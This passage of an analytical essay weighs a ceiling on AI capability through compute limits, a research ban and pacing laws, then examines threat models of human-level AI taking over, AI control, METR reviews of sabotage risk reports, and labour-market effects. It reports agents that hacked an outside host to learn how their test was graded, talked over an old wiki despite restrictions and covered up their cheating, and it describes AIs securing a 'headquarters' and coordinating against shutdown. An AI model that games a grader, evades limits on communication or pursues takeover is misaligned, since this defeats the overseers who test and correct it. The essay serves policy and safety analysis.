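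The bottom row is the optimistic case for a limit. It uses Hans Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for methods that help equally at every scale, because a strict limit on size would reduce the gains that depend on large training runs. If that estimate still holds, a low limit could last for generations. But their data end before reinforcement learning transformed the field, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that much has changed since. Erosion is unlikely to be as slow as 9 percent a year.

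A law could lower its limit every year to keep pace. The regulator would then have to know *g*, which specialists can estimate only to within a factor of several, and the limit would eventually cover computers that people use for games and film-making. MIRI prefers to slow the research itself. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a single 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. A few more advances of that kind might make training possible on consumer hardware, and any ban would then have to be far more intrusive. MIRI accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking. It guesses that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies. Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, as they would with anyone enriching uranium in a garage.

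The 99.9 percent is a guess, but the general point is sound. Research depends on funding, conferences and colleagues, and a ban would remove most of them. Human-level AI badly weakens this argument, because a company that may legally run 100,000 copies of a good researcher can have them work on algorithms inside one building, without recruiting anyone, publishing anything or trusting an accomplice. The work would look much like any other use of the same chips. thezvi reports METR's conclusion that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, so this kind of research is well under way.

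A ceiling at human level is harder to enforce than a lower one. If the permitted systems could not do AI research, inspectors would only have to watch human scientists and large training runs. Human-level systems could do that research, so inspectors would also have to know what those systems are working on.

A law restricting that work would need to define it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that would let a regulator limit the compute companies use to improve AI. The definition has to still apply when companies relabel their projects, and be simple enough for experts to agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but it would also restrict safety research and block the public from using the models. They make exceptions for both and otherwise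 err on the strict side, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less harm than missing one that speeds up AI. They also ignore work that uses little compute. That is sensible for slowing a company down, but it leaves a gap in a permanent ban, because discovering an important idea may take very little compute.

### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would slow AI development without setting a permanent ceiling. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

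Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five parts of Amodei's plan. Companies would have to assess a leading model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each laboratory, as supervisors do in banks. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to help develop its successors, except in safety work. Regulators could also stop the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute but has not proposed any values for them.

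The waiting period directly slows recursive self-improvement. If a new generation takes three months to train, the wait lengthens each cycle to five or six months. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however good the research is, which rules out infinite growth in a finite time.

Capability could still rise a long way, because the plan limits the number of steps but not their size. Older models could continue the research while the newest one waited. Since the wait applies only to a *much* more capable model, a company might divide a large improvement into several small ones. The final part of the plan could work as a ceiling, but only if safety research stalled or the regulator demanded a very high standard.

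Supporters of a ban think a slowdown is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's response that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Much of the dispute depends on that assumption. If careful engineering is enough, a slowdown gives engineers useful extra months, but it mainly postpones the problem if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence at all.

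### Who could check

Anthropic has already adopted milder versions of these rules, but outsiders can verify little about them. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The blog's author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic also reported a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides for itself when it has done enough and which projects count as safety work during the 14 days.

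Outside evaluators would help, but giving them access does not guarantee that the public learns much. METR spent months inside Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. That concern is hard to dismiss, because published details of better methods would help everyone else get around a limit on compute. Inspectors checking compliance with a ban would face the same difficulty, and would probably have to keep much of their evidence from the public.

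Criminal penalties such as those in the Sanders and Casar bill give companies a reason to obey, but only if inspectors have a fair chance of catching violations. Inspectors probably have that chance today with a limit on large training runs, but not with a limit on what copies of a legal model may work on.

### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to any national limit is that another country will ignore it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian states, and that if they slow down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

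ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States has more room to slow down than this suggests, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese laboratories train on the output of American models, copy methods that already work, and benefit from leaks. They are about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American work in these ways. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. Also, if each step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about a third of a step.

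These estimates are rough, and they support a slowdown much better than a permanent ceiling. A country that stopped for good would eventually lose its lead, whether that lead was 6 months or 14. A lasting ceiling therefore needs an agreement that includes China, and Sanders and Casar would make such agreements a goal of American policy.

Some people in Washington want to extend America's lead in AI before slowing down. When Qian asked several of them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, but they always implied that it should be larger. One way to extend the lead is to advance American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, so this policy could bring about what a limit is supposed to prevent.

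Aguirre argues that even the winner of such a race would be in danger. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he lists four ways the race could end: the competitors stop, one of them wins and prevents the others from continuing, they destroy one another's ability to compete, or they all reach superintelligence together. Nuclear-armed rivals would see a country about to win as a mortal threat and would have strong reason to sabotage or attack it first. If the winner could not control its AI, everyone would lose. On this view, governments that understood these dangers would want a treaty out of self-interest.

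The argument is persuasive about superintelligence, but it can affect what governments do only if they believe it. A government that expects to control its AI, and to hide its progress until it is too late for others to attack, would still be tempted to cheat. The temptation grows if everyone else has stopped at human level, because a small advance would then be enough to take the lead. A treaty would need inspections that could detect a violation early enough for the other members to respond.

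### Who would write the rules

Critics also distrust the people who would enforce a limit. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the leading laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it.

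Amodei's plan answers part of this. The rules would apply only to the companies with the most advanced models, so a start-up would be exempt until it caught up with them. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for damage, whereas a business looking for protection would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic's preferred compute threshold would also cover more of its own models. Large companies could still influence a regulator once it exists, and they would employ most of the experts it needed to hire. A simple numerical limit, such as MIRI's, leaves less room for lobbying than a judgment about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, but it would also block capable models that are safe.

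Altman and Brockman also worry about concentrated power, and want companies and countries to keep competing because competition helps prevent it. A ceiling on capability might help at first. Trailing companies could catch up with a leader that had to stop, and after a few years many might offer models of about the same quality. The advantage would then pass to whoever owned the most chips and could run the most copies.

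## Takeover by AI that is no smarter than people

Millions of copies of a human-level AI could give their owner an advantage over every rival. If the copies pursued their own goals, they might also gain an advantage over their owner.

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defines it, if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a government, a single AI or a large group of AIs, and the advantage depends on its power relative to everyone else's. Even a very large lead can be insufficient. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not come to rule the world.

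In the older argument for AI risk, an intelligence explosion gives AI the advantage it needs to take over, so nobody had to work out exactly what a takeover requires. Those requirements matter much more if a ceiling keeps AI near human level.

### One skill against one defence

*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) argues that a sudden jump to superintelligence would be enough for a takeover but is not necessary. An AI needs only one form of attack that overpowers humanity's defences, such as biological warfare, and moderate skill at logistics and production. It would not need to be better than people at most other things.

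Where attack is easier than defence, a small lead might be enough for a takeover. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observes that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders because laws and bureaucracy do not slow them down. Defenders also have to stop every attack, since an attacker needs only one success. But Schneier adds that society usually wins, because attackers can rarely do enough damage to bring it down.

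A destructive plan also requires the ability to rebuild. An AI that runs on electricity from human power stations would destroy itself if it destroyed the people who operate them. No AI in 2026 could keep power stations, mines and chip factories going without people, so this condition currently rules out most destructive plans. It may not do so for long, because automation makes it steadily easier for AI to survive without people, as the AI researcher Vadim Kosoy pointed out in reply to Sotala. A ceiling on capability would not prevent that automation. Sotala also allows that an AI expecting people to delete it might attack even if it was unsure whether it could rebuild.

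How capable an AI has to be to take over also depends on its goals. A system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use crude and destructive methods. One whose goal was the happiness of people now alive would have to take control without killing many of them, which would probably require more skill.

AI could dominate people without mass killing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any realistic way to regain influence over the future. AI that kept people working would not need to rebuild anything, but it would need to control them indefinitely, which human governments have found difficult.

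### Whether the explosion or the takeover comes first

An intelligence explosion can begin once AI is sufficiently better than people at building AI, and a takeover becomes possible once it is sufficiently better than them at gaining and keeping power. AI could become good enough at either skill first.

If AI becomes good enough at building AI before it becomes good enough at gaining power, a takeover would come after the intelligence explosion, from a system vastly more capable than people. If it becomes good enough at gaining power first, the attempt would come from a system with only a small lead. That system would probably take over more slowly, have a less decisive advantage, and be more likely to fail. Several AIs might also reach this point together and compete with one another. Containment measures would be more useful too, because they might hold a system about as clever as a good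 human hacker, while trying to contain a superintelligence is probably hopeless.

So far, AI seems to be improving faster at AI research than at gaining power. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Without a ceiling on capability, an intelligence explosion would therefore probably come before a takeover.

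A ceiling on the quality of AI's intelligence helps because it prevents the more dangerous order, in which AI becomes far smarter than any human and then attempts a takeover. AI might still attempt a takeover without that advantage. The number of copies could also still explode, and a large enough population might regain much of the advantage that the ceiling takes away.

### Outnumbering people

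In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that if people somehow built human-level AIs that cooperated to overthrow humanity, the AIs could win. By his estimate, the first developer could run hundreds of millions of copies. Each might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, and their earnings could pay for more computers until their economy was at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky does not find their lack of bodies very reassuring, and compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

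In Karnofsky's main scenario, people do most of the work of making AI powerful, because it is profitable. Companies use AI throughout the economy, and perhaps to control robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well, since an isolated revolt would fail, and people keep giving them more responsibility. The AIs' main weakness is that most of them run in a few large data centres, which people could shut down. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls a "headquarters", a place where they can run servers and build equipment safely. They might get one by recruiting human allies or by hiding what they are doing on a company's own computers. They could then expand until attacking them would bring heavy losses, as attacking many small countries would today.

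Keeping the number of copies low might not prevent this. If many computers could run human-level AI, one escaped copy could get access to some of them and multiply. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A limit on copies is therefore much safer if hardware is limited too.

The huge number of AI copies matters less to the argument than it appears to. A company that suddenly acquired 100 million workers would struggle to organise them and find them useful jobs. New inventions also need factories, tests and permits, and the first developer might have only six months to two years to turn research into physical power before competitors caught up. But a takeover might need far fewer than 100 million copies, since a few thousand in charge of an army's drones could be more dangerous than a million writing software.

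Governments could make the scenario more likely without intending to. If they saw human-level AI as essential to national security, they would probably use it for weapons and surveillance. They would also have reason to keep it in fortified data centres with their own power supplies, to protect it from foreign spies and missiles. An AI that tried to take over would then already have something much like the headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario, with soldiers guarding it as well. A country that was behind in the race might skip safety work to catch up, so the second human-level AI could be more dangerous than the first.

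Karnofsky argues persuasively that a large, united and hostile population of AIs would be extremely dangerous even if none of them was smarter than a person. He doesn't explain why AIs would turn against people, and says openly that he is leaving that question for later essays. The risk therefore depends on how likely such a population is to arise and whether people could stop it in time.

### Would copies work together?

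Copies of one model would probably cooperate. They have the same training and tendencies, so each can predict fairly well what the others will do. Developers also train them to work in teams. If one copy has a dangerous goal, the rest may well share it, whereas a human conspirator has to find people who already agree or persuade others. Models from different companies could also be alike if developers copy each other's successful training methods.

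But copies with the same training do not always have the same aims. If each copy tries to do what its own user wants, two copies with different users may work against each other. Salib's point about goals that refer to the AI itself leads to the same result, since a million copies that each want resources for themselves would compete with one another. Conspiracy is also risky for AIs, because a copy invited to rebel would have trouble telling whether the invitation came from another copy or from a developer testing its loyalty.

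In 2026, AI agents worked together against their instructions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the test was graded. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on communication.

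Sceptics do not see this as the start of a revolt. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that the agents communicated in secret, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition. That is probably right but only partly reassuring. The agents could cause harm together without being hostile to people, because they all had the same incentive to score highly.

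To take over, the agents would also need a common goal that lasted beyond a single task, and they would have to cooperate across companies whose systems do not normally communicate. The Hugging Face incident shows that large groups of agents can cooperate against the rules, but not that they would pursue a lasting goal of their own.

### Rival AIs and loyal AIs

A common objection is that many companies and governments will have human-level AI, so no single AI could dominate. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs does not help people if the AIs all have goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate. His reply does not apply if a large share of AIs remain loyal, because a rebellious group would then have to defeat people who had AI help of their own.

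The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough to keep AI under control, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because new models require a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly. He concludes that people can make mistakes and learn from them. Yudkowsky still fears that there will not be enough time to do so.

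A ceiling strengthens Garriga-Alonso's argument, since no new model could be far ahead of the loyal ones already in use. But that argument is about one model overtaking all the others. Karnofsky worries that many models of similar ability could become dangerous together, and smooth progress does not rule that out. If every copy of a popular model has the same hidden flaw, most of the models in use could be disloyal.

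Loyal AIs would be a better safeguard if they came from several developers with different training methods, because they would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. They would still face the problem Schneier describes, that a defender has to protect every important computer system while an equally intelligent attacker can choose the weakest one.

### Could people switch off the servers?

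The obvious response to an AI revolt is to switch off the servers, and Karnofsky agrees that being able to do this would make a takeover harder. People could probably end a conspiracy if they discovered it while the AIs still depended on large data centres.

AI that people depended on would be harder to shut down. If the same models ran hospitals, payments and deliveries, a complete shutdown could itself be a disaster, and officials would hesitate unless the evidence was very clear. Companies would object to losing their AI workforce on suspicion alone. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies would also legally own the AIs' headquarters, so the authorities might have no obvious reason to raid it.

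AI would also gradually become harder to shut down as it became more efficient to run. Once a copy could run on a laptop, turning off the large data centres would no longer be enough to stop it, even if AI had never become any smarter.

Developers would do better to limit what AI can reach. Researchers call this "AI control", meaning security that still works if an AI system does not follow its instructions. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view* argues that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. It does not present the problem as solved, and argues that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, practical tools and organisations that use them. A ceiling would make control much easier, because engineers could keep improving their defences against AI of roughly the same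 ability.

### Would failed attempts give warning?

If AI had only a small lead, failed takeover attempts would probably come before a successful one. A takeover would involve many steps, any of which could go wrong, and some AIs would make clumsy attempts with no real chance of success.

Failed takeover attempts help defenders only if people learn from them. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. If people learn nothing, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If people respond to every failure by making the next attempt a tenth less likely to succeed, that chance falls below 10 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but the difference shows how much a slow response could increase the risk.

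Karnofsky expects some warnings but doubts they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them. If AIs waited until they were likely to win, the failed attempts would come mainly from the less patient ones, and people might conclude that the rest were safe.

People can also miss a warning sign that has already appeared. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, so Anthropic didn't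 find the fourth until August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

These models believed, or at least had reason to believe, that they were doing what the testers wanted. If Anthropic could overlook what they did for seven months, it could also overlook a model that was trying to hide. The larger search is more encouraging, since it shows that a company can examine a huge number of records with AI help once it decides to.

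Even when people find an incident, they may disagree about what it means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that a configuration error had caused the break-ins and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. Similarly, many AI safety researchers saw OpenAI's incident as a failure of alignment, while security specialists thought the company had neglected basic precautions. Better security would help whichever side is right, but if companies only correct the configuration, they may never find out whether the model was part of the problem.

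### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A takeover attempt might well begin inside an AI company, which uses its newest models before anyone else has them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a first attempt to assess the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own reports on the subject.

Anthropic published its first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned AI contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not quite negligible. Karnofsky was one of the four who wrote it, so he evidently did not think the danger he had described in 2022 was close. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*,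 2026).

Anthropic supports the new rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) by arguing that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that a severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from more limited misalignment.

On 20 October 2026, METR published its review of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic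 left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR had little opportunity to check Anthropic's claims for itself. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed parts of it, but did neither. The review's criticism is therefore more informative than its agreement.

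Earlier reviews had also relied on evidence that could go out of date. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its agreement partly on what models could not do at the time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, relied in part on several weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Several weeks without a major incident are good evidence that a model does not misbehave often, but much weaker evidence that it is not waiting for an opportunity to do so.

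If the risk is low mainly because AI has limited capability, a ceiling could help keep it low. Without a ceiling, each new generation weakens that protection, and safeguards have to improve fast enough to replace it. On this evidence, a ceiling at the level of the models that METR reviewed would be valuable even without further progress on alignment.

But a ceiling at human level could be well above those models. They were already superhuman in some fields, but lacked the reliability and judgment of a good professional on long jobs. A later system could gain both, and become much better at hiding its actions, while remaining no more capable than the best people. METR's conclusion would not apply to that system, or to a world in which companies run thousands of times as many copies and give them control of factories and weapons. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that dangerous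 capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so people might not see the change coming.

### What a ceiling does for the defenders

A ceiling would keep any attacker's lead over people small in most skills, so one mistake could ruin its plan and a competent defence could succeed. It would also give engineers years to study the same generation of models, look for hidden goals and fix the software weaknesses those models are good at finding. Governments could use the time to practise shutting down data centres and to keep essential services able to run without AI. These measures would do little against a superintelligence that arrived within months, but they could be enough against a group of AIs no smarter than the people and AIs opposing them.

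The extra time would also let AI spread into factories, power grids and armies, and become cheap enough to run almost anywhere. People would have their best chance of stopping a takeover in the early years, while AI still depended on machines that only people could keep running.

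## Replacement of human labour

A company can save money by replacing a worker with AI that is no better at the job but cheaper, so AI could replace most human labour without any superhuman ability. In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computation into every kind of work that people do. He treats superintelligence as a separate idea and leaves it out of his model, but workers' share of the economy's income still falls towards zero in that model.

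### How computation caps a wage

Once computers can do a job, no employer has to pay a person more for it than the computation costs. If *n* chips together do the job at the worker's pace, and each costs *p* an hour to rent, the most the worker can earn is

wage cap = *n* × *p*.

The average US private-sector wage was $38.10 an hour in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. If matching a worker on that wage takes 10^16 FLOP per second, the low end of the range that Restrepo cites for the human brain, the job needs 25 H100 chips, each of which manages about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the worker's wage would be capped at $50 an hour, so the worker is still cheaper than the AI.

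The table shows how the cap changes if the cost of the computation halves every year or falls by a factor of 3.2 a year, the rate Tadepalli gives for better algorithms alone.

| Years from now | Cost halves each year | Cost falls 3.2-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 1 | $25.00 | $15.63 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $4.88 |
| 3 | $6.25 | $1.53 |
| 5 | $1.56 | $0.15 |

The cap drops below the worker's present wage within five months at the slower rate and three months at the faster one. A higher starting cost would only delay this. At the top of Restrepo's range for the brain, 10^18 FLOP per second, the AI would cost $5,000 an hour at first, but the cap would fall to the present wage of $38.10 after seven years at the slower rate, or just over four at the faster one. A ceiling on quality would not prevent this, because the AI doesn't have to get any smarter for the cap to fall.

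The AI's mistakes raise the cap on wages. Suppose a company tries the AI first, pays someone to check the result, and gives the failures to a worker. If the computation costs *a*, checking costs *k*, and the AI succeeds in a share *q* of cases, a worker can earn up to (*a* + *k*)/*q* before the company prefers the AI. With computation at $6.25, six minutes of checking at the average wage ($3.81), and a success rate of 80 percent, the cap rises from $6.25 to $12.58. At a success rate of 16.1 percent, the best result reported so far on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the cap is over $62. A worker earning the average wage would keep the job at that success rate, even though the computation costs a sixth of the wage. A company that could tell in advance which projects the AI would get right could avoid much of the cost of failures, so a low average success rate protects workers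 less than the formula implies.

A shortage of chips would also protect workers. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 FLOP per second, using an estimate from early 2023. If replacing one worker takes 10^16 FLOP per second, that is enough to replace 100,000 people. Karnofsky's much lower figure of 10^14 for each copy of the AI raises the number to 10 million, still far below the US labour force alone, which is about 170 million. Capacity has grown since 2023, but if employers everywhere tried to replace their staff at once, they would bid up the price of chips, and the chips would go to the most valuable work first.

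The dollar figures in the table can make workers look poorer than they would be. In Restrepo's model, if AI becomes twice as efficient at every kind of work, an hour of human work saves half as much computation, but each unit of computation produces twice as much, so the worker's wage buys the same amount as before. Real wages fall when AI improves faster at a person's job than at making the things that person buys. A translator who rents a flat in a large city could be worse off, because AI makes translation cheap but does little to increase the supply of land.

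### Why economic models disagree

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, moving goods and doing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality and live performance. As computing power grows, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still work alongside it. Some supplementary work is still done entirely by people because computing power is more valuable in other uses, but wages for that work cannot exceed the cost of automating it.

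Output then grows in step with computing power, while the human contribution stays about the same. Workers receive at most half of all income if computers supply as much useful computation as people do, and at most 1 percent if computers supply 99 times as much. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the future he describes "we would not be missed".

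Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much outside it. This holds only if computation and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the resulting losses would be limited, because AI would help increase the supply of such resources. The argument also applies only to total wages, and the pay of a person with a single skill can fall sharply as soon as AI can do the same work.

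Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about wages. They rank tasks by complexity, assume that AI takes over increasingly complex ones, and find that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If AI eventually does every task that people can do, wages collapse. Wages can fall before then if automation displaces people faster than the economy builds the capital for them to work with elsewhere.

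Workers do well in this model only if there are always harder tasks that AI can't yet do. Nottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that people keep their share of income, at least at first, when the complexity of possible tasks has no upper limit, and lose it when there is one. A ceiling on AI could therefore greatly benefit workers if it kept AI from doing the hardest tasks people do. A ceiling exactly at human level would not help, because AI could then do every task that a person can.

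People might keep doing physical work for longer than mental work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks cost more to automate than mental ones. Workers can then keep a positive share of income even with unlimited computing power. This depends on some physical tasks remaining too expensive to automate, which is far from certain if human-level AI can help develop better robots.

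Other economists expect the remaining human tasks to slow the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain with weak links, in which plenty of one input does little to make up for a shortage of another. Machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. But the gains remain small until machines do nearly everything. For example, suppose a share *s* of all work becomes free and unlimited while the amount of everything else stays fixed. If tasks are about as hard to substitute for one another as many economists assume (an elasticity of 0.5), output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Output would rise by 11 percent if a tenth of all work became free, and tenfold if nine tenths did.

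Weak links, the tasks AI cannot yet do, protect workers for a while because people who can do them become the scarce resource. That protection ends when AI can do those tasks too, so the dispute is largely about timing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a projection by Jones and Tonetti that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 percent a year by then. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

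The economist Daron Acemoglu's low estimates come from a simple multiplication, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also use as an approximation. The gain in productivity is roughly

labour's share of costs × share of tasks AI affects × how widely people use it × saving on each use.

In their most modest scenario for 2030, the product is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.7 percent, and GDP ends up 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, which they say is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. In their most extreme scenario, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the last three numbers, which economists can measure as AI spreads. Low values are hard to defend for AI that can do most of what people do, unless companies are very slow to use it.

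### Wages, the labour share and unemployment

Falling wages, a falling labour share and unemployment can each happen without the others, though debates about AI and work often treat them as the same thing. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker rises by a third while the labour share falls by a quarter, the average wage does not change.

Korinek and colleagues calculate all three for the United States in 2030, in a paper published by Anthropic's research institute. They count jobs in management, the professions, sales and offices as "cognitive". They give no probabilities for the scenarios.

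| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI performs or assists | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
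| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the extreme scenario does not require superhuman AI. In that scenario, AI takes part in about half of today's cognitive work and slightly more than doubles productivity in that work. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The average wage still rises, because fewer people have jobs and wages outside the cognitive group go up.

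How quickly employers cut pay determines whether cognitive workers lose income or jobs. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusts at once, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their wages end up 42 percent lower than without AI. If pay adjusts very slowly, their wages are 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent are unemployed.

Whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in the extreme scenario depends on the supply of capital. If investors provide as much capital as is needed at the usual return, the average wage is 30 percent higher than without AI. If the supply of capital responds only weakly, it is 9 percent lower. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. The role of capital supply helps explain why their conclusions differ from Restrepo's.

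The scenarios probably understate how much displaced workers would lose. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. The large pay rises in manual jobs might not last much beyond then.

### What had happened by late 2026

The most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of US companies that use the payroll firm ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

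Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 percent.

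Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the textbook knowledge new graduates bring but makes experienced staff more productive.

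They call their findings early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. There are several other possible causes:

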